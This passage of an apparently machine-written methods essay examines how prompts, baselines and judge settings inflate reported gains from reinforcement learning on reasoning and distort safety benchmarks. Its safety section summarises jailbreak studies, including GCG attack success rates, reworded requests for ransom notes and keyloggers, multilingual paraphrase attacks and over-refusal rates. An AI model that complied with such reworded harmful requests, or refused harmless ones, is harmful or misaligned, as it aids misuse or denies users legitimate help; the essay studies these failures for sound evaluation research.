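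The 82% depends on the programs and models in the study. On one set of ARC-Challenge responses, the gain was 30.6 points with programs that read only the box, 9.8 with Lyu's own program, and 1.0 with a public program that also reads letters in the text. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% of the gain was due to format, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also wrote the prompts and chose which programs to apply to each benchmark, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result.

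On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems), by contrast, 96% to 97% of readable responses contained a box both before and after training. Programs that read only the box therefore measured almost no gain from format. Large gains on MATH-500 need an explanation other than answers moving into the box.

### Unequal search

A baseline can also look weak because nobody searched for a good template for it. Researchers might choose the best of 10 templates for a new method but run the baseline once with a default. If scores across templates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 10 is on average 4.6 points above the mean, and that difference would look like a gain from training even if training did nothing.

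The false gain varies widely by chance around its average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 templates beats the single default 10 times out of 11, and the false gain exceeds 8 points about one time in six. Searching 100 templates raises the average false gain to 7.5 points. Choosing the best of several training checkpoints by their test scores inflates the gain in the same way.

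Still, a search of this size can produce a gain of 20 points only if scores vary by much more than 3 points between templates, as they do for the model at the centre of the best-known dispute over baselines.

### Random rewards and an irrelevant prompt

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, but replaced the correct answers with progressively worse signals. One version rewarded the answer the untrained model gave most often. Another rewarded any response with something in a box, and a third rewarded answers that matched a known wrong one. The most extreme version gave each response a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content.

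The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The paper reports that training raised this score by 29.1 points with true rewards and 21.4 with random ones. An early write-up gave the same gain for random rewards but 28.8 points for true ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned new mathematics from them.

Spurious Rewards then found that a meaningless prompt helped the untrained model almost as much. This prompt placed the question in filler text that the typesetting system LaTeX generates for testing page layouts. The model scored about 68.8% with it, 19.4 points higher than with its default prompt. The filler text also beat the prompts from two other evaluations of the same model.

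A more sensible change had a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. This large prompt-by-system interaction means that no single version of the sentence would be fair to all three models.

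The model trained on random rewards scored 70.8%, only 2 points (10 of 500 questions) above the untrained model with the filler text. Chance could easily produce that difference. So the filler text alone gave the untrained model nearly all of the gain seen with random rewards.

### The critique of the baseline

In their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers about reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the papers' scores for untrained models with scores from official releases and a standardized evaluation. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was well below those figures. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the standardized evaluation gave 64.3%, 14.9 points higher than the baseline in *Spurious Rewards*.

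The table subtracts each baseline from the scores of the trained models.

| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Known wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Measured against the higher baseline, the gain from true rewards falls by half and the gain from random rewards by more than two thirds. The model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box scores slightly below that baseline.

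A commenter on the essay objected that the last column combines the trained model's score from one set-up with the untrained model's score from another. If the better set-up would also have added 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gain would be about right. To settle this, someone would have to run the same evaluation on both models.

One of the essay's three writers agreed that this would be the ideal test but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. He asked for papers to publish the models' individual responses so that others could see what had gone wrong. The writers' main point, he wrote, was that if changing the evaluation settings can raise the score, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. The commenter settled on a weaker reading of the essay, in which the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions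 but had not been shown to be wrong.

That reading seems right for random rewards. For true rewards, the standardized evaluation offers only indirect evidence. It includes three other models that different groups trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and they scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% in *Spurious Rewards*. An extra 14.9 points would have taken the *Spurious Rewards* model to 93.4%, far above the 82.9% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The better set-up therefore probably helps mainly the untrained model, although the training recipes differ.

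The comparison can also be unfair to the trained models, though this is a smaller problem. Some of the official Qwen scores in the essay come from prompts with solved examples, while the trained models often had none. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable test of the claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the trained model would gain from the same examples.

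Shao and colleagues say that their results hold across several prompts, even though the untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. But the gain can't be the same size under all of them. Under the filler text, the trained model would have to reach about 90% for the gain to be 21.4 points.

### The same evaluation for both models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) carried out the standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran trained and untrained models on the same software, tuned the sampling settings for each model and used its appropriate chat template. They averaged three runs on MATH-500 and ten on smaller tests such as AIME, a yearly mathematics competition with 30 questions. The table gives some of their results in percent.

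| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| **R1-Distill 1.5B, before further training** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | 86.6 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Measured against a better baseline, reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced a clear gain on MATH-500, but one much smaller than 29 points. SimpleRL-Zoo gained 12.6 points over the untrained model, and the other two gained 12.2 and 15.1.

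The models in the lower half of the table start from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Most of their gains over it were not statistically significant. Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of its three versions, or for STILL-3. Only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks.

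Part of the usual gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution, which the distilled model had already learned. That would explain the difference between the two halves. But the distilled model also started at 84.9% on MATH-500, which left less room for any improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A standardized evaluation doesn't guarantee a well-prompted baseline either. In the same study, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Lyu found that nearly all of the base model's responses ran to the length limit, so its score may reflect its failure to stop and state an answer more than its mathematical ability. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64.3% isn't the highest score that prompting can produce, because the filler text did better than the standardized evaluation's prompt.

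### What else differs between two evaluations

The prompt may not explain the whole difference between 49.4% and 64.3%, because the two evaluations could also differ in their sampling settings, length limits and software. Hochlehnert and colleagues show that such choices affect results.

- **Random seeds.** Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in the seed. One question is worth 3.3 points on this test, so a single run says little.
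- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Changing it moved scores by up to 15 points.
- **Hardware.** One model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.
- **Output length.** A low limit cuts off responses before the model reaches its answer, which lowers scores most on problems that need long solutions.

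They separately tested three prompt formats: a mathematics prompt inside the chat template, the chat template alone, and the bare question. Most models did best with the mathematics prompt inside the template, and instruction-tuned models consistently lost accuracy without a template. They note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no prompt at all, so a template that is right for the trained model could be wrong for its baseline.

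Evidence that a prompt alone can create a gap this large comes from *Spurious Rewards*, which changed only the prompt or the opening sentence for the untrained model, within one evaluation, and found increases of 19.4 and 15.0 points. Either increase is large enough to explain the 14.9-point difference between the two baselines, but this doesn't show that a prompt caused it.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some papers also allow the trained model many attempts per question and the baseline only a few. When they matched attempts, prompts and dataset versions, several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They still consider RLVR effective. They also warn that their comparison of reported and reproduced scores sometimes mixes different metrics, so it is better evidence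 that evaluation choices matter than of the size of the true gains.

Their results on factual questions may include another case of format learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492 questions, compared with only 76 for a version trained further on reasoning. On the questions both models answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.5%. The trained model's total score could rise just because it answered more often. Some of the missing answers may have been refusals to guess, and others may have been answers in the wrong format. The prompt could affect either.

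### Why random rewards helped at all

Correcting the baseline doesn't explain why random rewards changed the model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues noticed that the untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it used only words. After training on random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose above 90%.

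These figures can account for about half of the gain. If every solution had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points. Similarly, in a direct count across the different rewards, 58.3% of the average gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

The model changed how it worked as well as where it wrote the answer, so this is not quite format learning in the narrow sense. The format reward was for including a box, but its benefit disappeared when Shao and colleagues withheld it from any response that mentioned Python, so the gain seems to have come mainly from code. This affects the comparison with a baseline in the same way as format learning does, since one sentence in the prompt could produce much of the same change.

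Random rewards can favour code because of a detail of GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO generates several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, the increases and decreases in any response's probability should cancel out. But GRPO also limits how far each update can go, which is called clipping, and Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already tended to do. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared.

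Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was initially more likely, while a standard algorithm did not. Chen et al. (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2026) agree that clipping makes the model's output more predictable under random rewards, but found that predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy.

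### Memorized test questions

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a useless reward might then just make the model more likely to recall solutions it had already seen.

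Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards gave steady improvement on these problems, but random or incorrect rewards did not. The AIME results show a similar pattern. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, no reward other than the true one added more than 4.5. In the standardized evaluation, LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025.

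Contamination isn't a complete explanation either. Chen et al. argue that random rewards can help even without it, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers of the model and interprets it as a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model initially got wrong only because of a bad prompt.

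Contamination and a poor baseline can both be present. The filler text raised the untrained model's score, so the model could already recall or work out the additional answers before training. The 19.4 points are missing from the baseline whichever it did. Contamination matters more for the gain that remains after correcting the baseline, because some of the 12.6 points that SimpleRL-Zoo gained on MATH-500 could reflect better recall of familiar problems.

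The latest version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, still reports the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points. Its summary now states that the gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements", a position closer to that of its critics. The ICML conference version recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control.

Comparison with a model trained on random rewards largely corrects for a poorly prompted baseline. That model has had the same practice with the template as one trained on true rewards, so subtracting its score removes much of the benefit of that practice. On MATH-500, true rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones. This is a better estimate of how much the model learned from the correct answers than the full 29.1-point gain, although it covers only one model, and models may learn the format more slowly from random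 rewards than from true ones.

### Separating format learning from better reasoning

Training a second model on random rewards takes a lot of compute, and readers of a paper usually can't do it. If both the trained and untrained models are available, readers can run a test that takes less compute: score both models under several templates, then compare them using the best template for each.

1. Choose the templates before looking at any results. Include the training template, the one recommended for the untrained model, one with solved examples and a few other plausible ones.
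2. Run both models on the same questions under every template, with the same sampling settings and enough room to finish. Use an extraction rule that reads a stated answer wherever it appears.
3. Choose the best template for each model on one part of the questions, and compare the models on the rest. Both models must get the same number of templates to choose from.

The table continues the example from the start of the section, with two possible results of training. For simplicity, it assumes that the scores contain no noise.

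| Template | Untrained | Trained, first case | Trained, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training template | 49 | 66 | 77 |
| Recommended for the untrained model | 58 | 63 | 70 |
| With solved examples | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| Question only | 60 | 62 | 72 |
| Gain under the training template | | 17 | 28 |
| Average gain under the other three | | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| Gain under each model's best | | 1 | 12 |

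In the first case, almost the whole gain depends on the training template, so the model mostly learned to handle that template. In the second, 12 points remain when each model gets its best template, and the gain is similar under templates not used in training. Both papers would have overstated the gain by 16 points, because the untrained model scores that much lower with the training template than with its best one.

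A gain can also persist under most templates but disappear when each model uses its best one. In that case, training has made the model less dependent on a good prompt, which would help people who don't want to tune their prompts, even if the model can't solve any new problems.

The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.8% with the best prompt reported in *Spurious Rewards*, so the model trained on true rewards leads it by 9.7 points and the one trained on random rewards by 2.0. These leads would grow if the trained models did better under another template, and shrink if a better prompt were found for the untrained model.

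The test can't distinguish reasoning from memory, because a model can recall a solution under any template. Distinguishing them requires new questions, such as the arithmetic problems of Wu and colleagues.

Li and colleagues (2026) and Chilaka and colleagues (2026), both summarized by Lyu, controlled the prompt format given to each model and found that part of the gain remained. A third study, by Wang and Heckel, briefly trained every model, including the base models, on the benchmark's format and type of question. The gap between the base models and their trained versions, including SimpleRL-Zoo, then largely disappeared. But this extra training could also have taught the base models some of the skill that the trained versions had learned from the original method. Changing only the template avoids this problem because it doesn't alter either model.

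## How wording changes refusal and other safety measurements

The prompts used in a comparison can also make a new safety method look better than it is. Papers usually report the benefit of such a method as a drop in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. Wording can affect this rate at more points than it can affect an accuracy score.

### What safety evaluations count

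A typical evaluation sends a model a few hundred requests that it should decline, such as one for a ransom note. A judge model decides whether each response is harmful. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful response. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor help.

Other benchmarks count stereotyped choices to measure bias, or false statements to measure truthfulness. Some count over-refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, for example because a question about popping a balloon contains the word "stab".

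Someone has to choose text at four points in a safety evaluation:

1. the request, including any jailbreak text around it
2. the system message, which may tell the model what to decline
3. the chat template that wraps both
4. the judge's prompt, which may define what counts as harmful

The request, system message and chat template affect what the model writes, while the judge's prompt can change the score even when every response stays the same. In an accuracy test, a judge can compare the response with a reference answer. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that safety has no single correct answer of this kind, so a safety judge has to set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses itself.

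### One attack under six set-ups

In a case study for the conference paper *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran a single automated jailbreak attack, GCG, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The attack made many attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on a request if the judge classified any of the responses as harmful. They then changed small details of the set-up, using only settings that a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

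| Set-up | Attack success rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, with a system message | 77% | (starting point) |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% | the chat template |
| No system message | 47% | the system message |
| Token filter from the attack's official software | 78% | what text the attack may use |
| More characters allowed | 73% | what text the attack may use |
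| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% | the model |

Of the four changes, only the change of chat template could have altered form alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the two templates carried the same system message. If one left it out, the prompts also differed in content. The other three changes affect the attack or the model, not the evaluator's template.

According to the paper's text, the 85% run also used the official token filter, but the paper's table lists the same strict filter as in the 77% run. The discrepancy probably makes little difference, since changing the filter alone moved the rate by only 1 point. The text also reports a 14-point drop for the compressed model, but that is relative to the 85% run, which used a different chat template. With the same template, compression lowered the rate by 6 points.

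With 100 requests, chance could explain the 8-point difference between the two chat templates. Both runs used the same requests, so the standard error of the difference depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. It would be 5.5 points if the runs had used separate sets of requests. The 30-point fall without a system message is far too large to be due to chance.

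The model looked safer without a system message, which may be surprising because developers often use these messages to make models safer. Beyer and colleagues don't explain the fall. The attack adapts its text to each set-up, so a lower rate could mean either that the model was more resistant or that the attack's search worked less well.

Whatever the cause, if a researcher measured the undefended model with a system message and the defended model without one, a defence that does nothing would appear to lower the attack success rate from 77% to 47%.

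A fault in the attack software can also make a model look much safer than it is. Llama 2 7B begins each reply with a space token that is invisible in the finished text. When Beyer and colleagues ran the attack without accounting for this token, it succeeded on 63% of requests instead of 91%.

### Rewording requests that a model had refused

Ordinary differences in phrasing may also affect whether a model refuses, even without an attack that searches for wording that works. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with requests for ransom notes, keyloggers and other malicious material that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused. He reworded each request 25 times and sorted the responses by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. The table counts partial and full compliance as failures.

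| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 65 | 66 |
| Reworded requests refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Original requests with at least one failure | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Same figure if failures were spread evenly | 67% | 74% |

The second and third rows describe the same responses. A model can refuse about 95% of the time and still fail at least once on nearly a third of the requests, because each request was tried 25 times.

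For comparison, the last row shows the share of requests that would have at least one failure if every rewording had the same independent 4.4% chance of getting past GPT-4o. That share is $1 - (1 - 0.044)^{25}$, or about 67%. The actual share was much lower because the failures were concentrated in 18 requests, where GPT-4o failed on about 16% of the versions. It refused all 25 versions of the other 47 requests.

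The content of a request predicted failures better than how Heverin reworded it, although the type of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect. GPT-4o failed on 16.0% of reworded requests for ransomware text and 6.7% of those for keylogger code. GPT-4.1 failed on 24.0% and 9.3%, respectively. Neither model failed on any request for malware code. The average failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many requests of each kind the benchmark contains.

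Some of the rewordings also changed what was requested, either to a high-level or non-operational description or to a more conceptual answer. A person might reasonably decline to write a ransom note but agree to describe what such notes tend to have in common. The same pattern in a model may reflect a sensible distinction, although Heverin counts any reply with potentially useful details as at least partial compliance.

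Other limits affect how we should read the figures:

- Every original request had been refused once, so any change could only be towards compliance.
- Heverin reports no repeats of the unchanged requests, so some failures might have happened without any rewording.
- The paper doesn't report a second person checking the hand-sorted responses.
- Both models are from before 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

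Heverin concludes that single-prompt tests overestimate safety. This is right if we want to know how many requests have at least one wording that gets the model to comply. But a test that picks one wording of each request at random would, on average, give the correct overall refusal rate, and would miss only how the failures are distributed.

The study also doesn't establish which of the two models is safer. GPT-4o's failure rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, but chance could produce that difference even if all the responses were independent. Versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the comparison even less certain.

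### Paraphrases in many languages

In a larger study, *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that the effect of paraphrasing depended on the dataset. They replaced the words that made English requests harmful with labelled gaps. They then translated the resulting sentence frames, wrote two paraphrases of each, and filled the gaps with different harmful details. Language models did most of this work and checked the results.

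On requests from the WildGuard dataset, the paraphrased frames led to more harmful responses than the main frame for all seven models tested, by up to 3.7 percentage points, but this did not hold for requests from the other dataset, HarmBench.

Neuwinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of request. HarmBench requests ask directly for something harmful, so a paraphrase mostly restates them, but WildGuard requests often place the harmful part inside a scenario designed to get around a model's training, and a paraphrase changes that scenario. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't test it by paraphrasing the scenario and the request separately.

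Some frames produced harmful responses only when their gaps were filled with certain details, and these frames accounted for between 60% and 100% of all the harmful responses. Testing only one set of details per frame would have missed about half of the frames that could produce a harmful response. Changing these details changes what the user is asking for, so it is not a change of form.

Translation had larger effects than paraphrasing and reversed some comparisons between models. Olmo 3.1 32B fulfilled none of the 200 original HarmBench requests in English, while Llama 3.3 70B fulfilled 13.0%. On the translated versions, Olmo's rate was 13.7% and Llama's was 5.3%. A comparison only in English would have favored Olmo, even though it was less safe in most other languages. The translated requests also contained new details, so language may not be the only cause.

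The study measured over-refusal with harmless requests built from the same frames. Qwen3.5 27B refused 3.5% of the harmless requests based on HarmBench, but 31.1% of a smaller set wrapped in jailbreak text. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, refused 10.2% of the first set and 5.3% of the second. The two sets contain different selections of requests, so the comparison is rough. Whether refusing the wrapped requests is a mistake is also debatable, since the jailbreak text may itself look like an attempt at misuse.

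Even without jailbreak text, people often disagree about which requests are harmless. In a small human study, safety experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. A high over-refusal rate may therefore partly reflect disagreement about the labels.

### Two defences that change places

Some defences consist only of text in the system message, so researchers who compare them are also comparing their wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two such messages in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. The role message tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and the task message tells it that its task is to give safe responses. Both also tell it to refuse harmful requests.

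The experiment combined 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with six known jailbreak texts and measured how often each model responded safely, with and without three solved examples of ordinary, harmless questions. The table gives the safe-response rate under the role message minus the rate under the task message, in percentage points.

| Model | No examples | Three harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
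| Qwen 7B Chat | −1.9 | +19.9 |
| Pangu 7B | −1.1 | +5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +2.8 | +12.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | +5.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | +13.4 | +13.3 |

Adding examples reversed which defence did better on two of the five models. On Qwen 7B Chat without examples, the task message did slightly better than the role message, at 96.5% to 94.6%. With examples, the task message fell to 75.3% and the role message rose to 95.2%. The examples, one of which asked for the capital of France, had nothing to do with safety.

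Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that examples generally strengthen role messages and weaken task messages. The evidence that they strengthen role messages is weak. The paper reports an average gain of 2.0 points for the role message with harmless examples, but that average excludes Qwen3's reasoning mode, where safety fell by 5.0 points. The average loss of 6.6 points reported for the task message includes that mode. Across all five models in the paper's table, the average change for the role message is only +0.1 points.

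Across the study's four datasets, adding harmless examples lowered the safe-response rate by an average of 0.6 points for the role message and 3.0 points for the task message. The standard deviations were 3.1 and 7.6 points, so the effect varied more from case to case than its average differed between the two messages.

The study also tested only one wording of each message. A different description of a safe assistant, or a different task message, might have done better or worse. The results therefore compare only these two messages. To compare the two kinds of defence, researchers would need to test several wordings of each.

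### The judge's prompt and the judge's habits

The judge's prompt can change a safety measurement even when the model's responses stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's prompt. With one judge model, the choice of version changed the measured share of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Some versions differed in more than wording because they asked the judge to assess a response one claim at a time.

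A difference of that size makes it risky to compare rates from papers that used different judging prompts. Even within one paper, a stricter judging prompt may affect some systems more than others. For example, a judge given the stricter prompt might count a refusal followed by background information as harmful, which would penalize only the models that respond this way.

Organizations have different rules about what counts as harmful, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* finds that judges mostly keep to their own boundary even when the prompt sets a different one. Other experiments show that a judge's verdicts can shift with the prompt's wording or structure. Together, these findings suggest that including a definition of harm in a judge's prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge applied it.

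The style of a response can also mislead a judge. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses in other styles while keeping their meaning. When the responses read like stories, the judge from HarmBench missed 24 more of every 100 harmful ones. Two other judges missed 20 and 12 more. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

The wording of a request can therefore affect the score indirectly, by changing how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge misses 10% of these and makes no other mistakes. The measured rate is 36%. If a new wording leads the model to put the same content in a story, and the judge now misses 34% of the harmful responses, the measured rate falls to 26.4%. The request then appears less dangerous, although the model reveals just as much.

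Beyer and colleagues describe a published comparison in which an automated judge may have created most of the gap between two models. Guan and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and about 78.9% of Claude's as safe, figures that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, Claude's more than o1's, so an apparently clear lead of 8.6 points for o1 shrank to 2 points, which chance could explain.

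A larger experiment found similar biases. It used ten attacks on 25 models, and two widely used judges scored more than 5 million responses. One judge was consistently stricter about what counted as a successful attack. A constant gap between the judges wouldn't affect comparisons between attacks or models, but the gap varied by up to 25 points between attacks and 24 points between models. The responses had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

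Changing the judge doesn't always have much effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge about 3,150 responses in ten languages, and the shares they labelled unsafe differed by only 1.9 percentage points. The judges could still have disagreed on individual responses in ways that cancelled out in the totals. All the responses also came from one model, so the result doesn't rule out a judge favouring some models over others.

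### A test where wording hardly mattered

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of truthfulness, found very small prompt effects. The study ranked models by how often they made false or unsupported statements. In a preliminary check, it tested Llama 2 7B and its chat version with five paraphrased instructions on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also tested three formats on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

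The standard deviation across prompts was at most 0.2 points on Natural Questions and about 1 point on TruthfulQA. The base model led the chat model by 4 points on Natural Questions (27% to 23%) and trailed it by 6 points on TruthfulQA (39% to 45%). Wording is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, at least within this set of prompts.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small because they tried only a few prompts, which were less varied than those in earlier studies. They also suggest that both tests depend mainly on recalling facts, which may be less sensitive to wording than reasoning or judging the surface features of a text. The solved examples in their standard prompts, eight for Natural Questions and six for TruthfulQA, may also have kept the effects small by showing the models how to answer.

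The result shouldn't be extended to refusals. Unlike recalling who wrote a book, deciding whether to help with a suspicious request can legitimately depend on phrasing, because phrasing can suggest what the user intends.

### The average and the worst case

When wordings give different results, someone has to decide which result to use. Suppose we test $N$ harmful requests under $W$ wordings, and let $h_{iw}$ be 1 if request $i$ gets a harmful response under wording $w$, and 0 otherwise. We can summarize the results in at least three ways:

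$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{NW}\sum_{i}\sum_{w} h_{iw},$$

$$\text{worst wording} = \max_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_{iw},$$

$$\text{any wording} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_w h_{iw}.$$

The average is the attack success rate under a wording picked at random. The worst-wording rate is the success rate of the single wording that works best for an attacker over the whole set of requests. The any-wording rate is the share of requests for which at least one wording works, so the attacker can use a different wording for each request. It is always at least as high as the worst-wording rate, which is always at least as high as the average. In Heverin's study, GPT-4o's average failure rate was 4.4% and its any-wording rate was 27.7%.

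The choice between these figures can change which defence looks better. The table shows hypothetical attack success rates (%) for two defences under five wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| Defence B | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

Defence A wins by 3 points on average but loses by 14 points on the worst wording. A paper that used one of the first four wordings would report that A was clearly safer, and one that used the fifth would report the opposite.

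The table doesn't give the any-wording rate. For defence B, it could be as low as 13% if the same requests get through every time, or as high as 60% if different requests get through under each wording. For defence A, the range is 27% to 45%. We would need the results for individual requests to know which defence does better against an attacker who keeps rephrasing.

Two models can rank differently by average and by worst attack success rate. Neuwinger and colleagues report attack success rates for three versions of the HarmBench requests: the English originals, translations, and translations with local names and organizations. Olmo's rates were 0.0%, 13.7% and 11.9%, and Apertus 8B's were 8.5%, 10.1% and 12.2%. With equal weight on each version, Olmo has the lower average (8.5% versus 10.3%), but it also has the higher worst rate (13.7% versus 12.2%). These versions differ in language and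 content as well as wording.

The average across wordings is usually the better summary for comparing two defences, because the researcher has no reason to favour a particular phrasing. The paper should test both defences on the same wordings. It should also report over-refusal, because a defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

In deployment decisions, the worst plausible wording may matter more than the average across wordings. Someone who wants harmful help can rephrase a request until the model complies, then share the wording that worked. How much the worst case matters also depends on how serious the harm is. An occasional rude joke may be tolerable, but even one useful answer about a dangerous weapon may not be.

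A model's average safety rate can be much higher than its worst case, even over a short list of known attacks. Wang and colleagues tested six jailbreak texts on Pangu 7B without a defence. The model responded safely to 84.3% of requests on average, but to 63.1% under the most effective text.

Worst-case figures are harder to measure fairly because, like spreads, they tend to rise with the number of wordings tried. Neuwinger and colleagues note that trying several of their jailbreak texts uncovered more failures because the attacker had more attempts, not because any single attempt was more effective.

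The judge's mistakes also accumulate across wordings. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. Its average attack success rate will be 1%, but with 25 wordings per request, its any-wording rate will be $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking flagged responses by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts. When few responses are flagged, this is quick and removes most of the problem.

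The worst case should cover only the text a user could change. If a company offers a model through its own service, it fixes the system message and chat template, so it should test the versions it will use and search for the worst wording of the request. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can replace the system message or template. Llama 3.1 8B's weights are public, so an attacker can choose the set-up that works best, which makes the 85% success rate in the study by Beyer and colleagues more relevant to the risk than the 47%.

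## Testing a gap against variation over prompts

Suppose a paper tests systems A and B on 1,000 questions under one template, and A scores 70% and B scores 63%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The 7-point gap is 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 11.1 points.

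This calculation allows for chance in the selection of questions. It supports the claim that A would also beat B on other questions of the same kind under the same template. It can't support a claim about other templates, because the paper used only one.

The table shows what the paper might have found if it had tested eight templates on the same 1,000 questions. The paper published the result for template 5.

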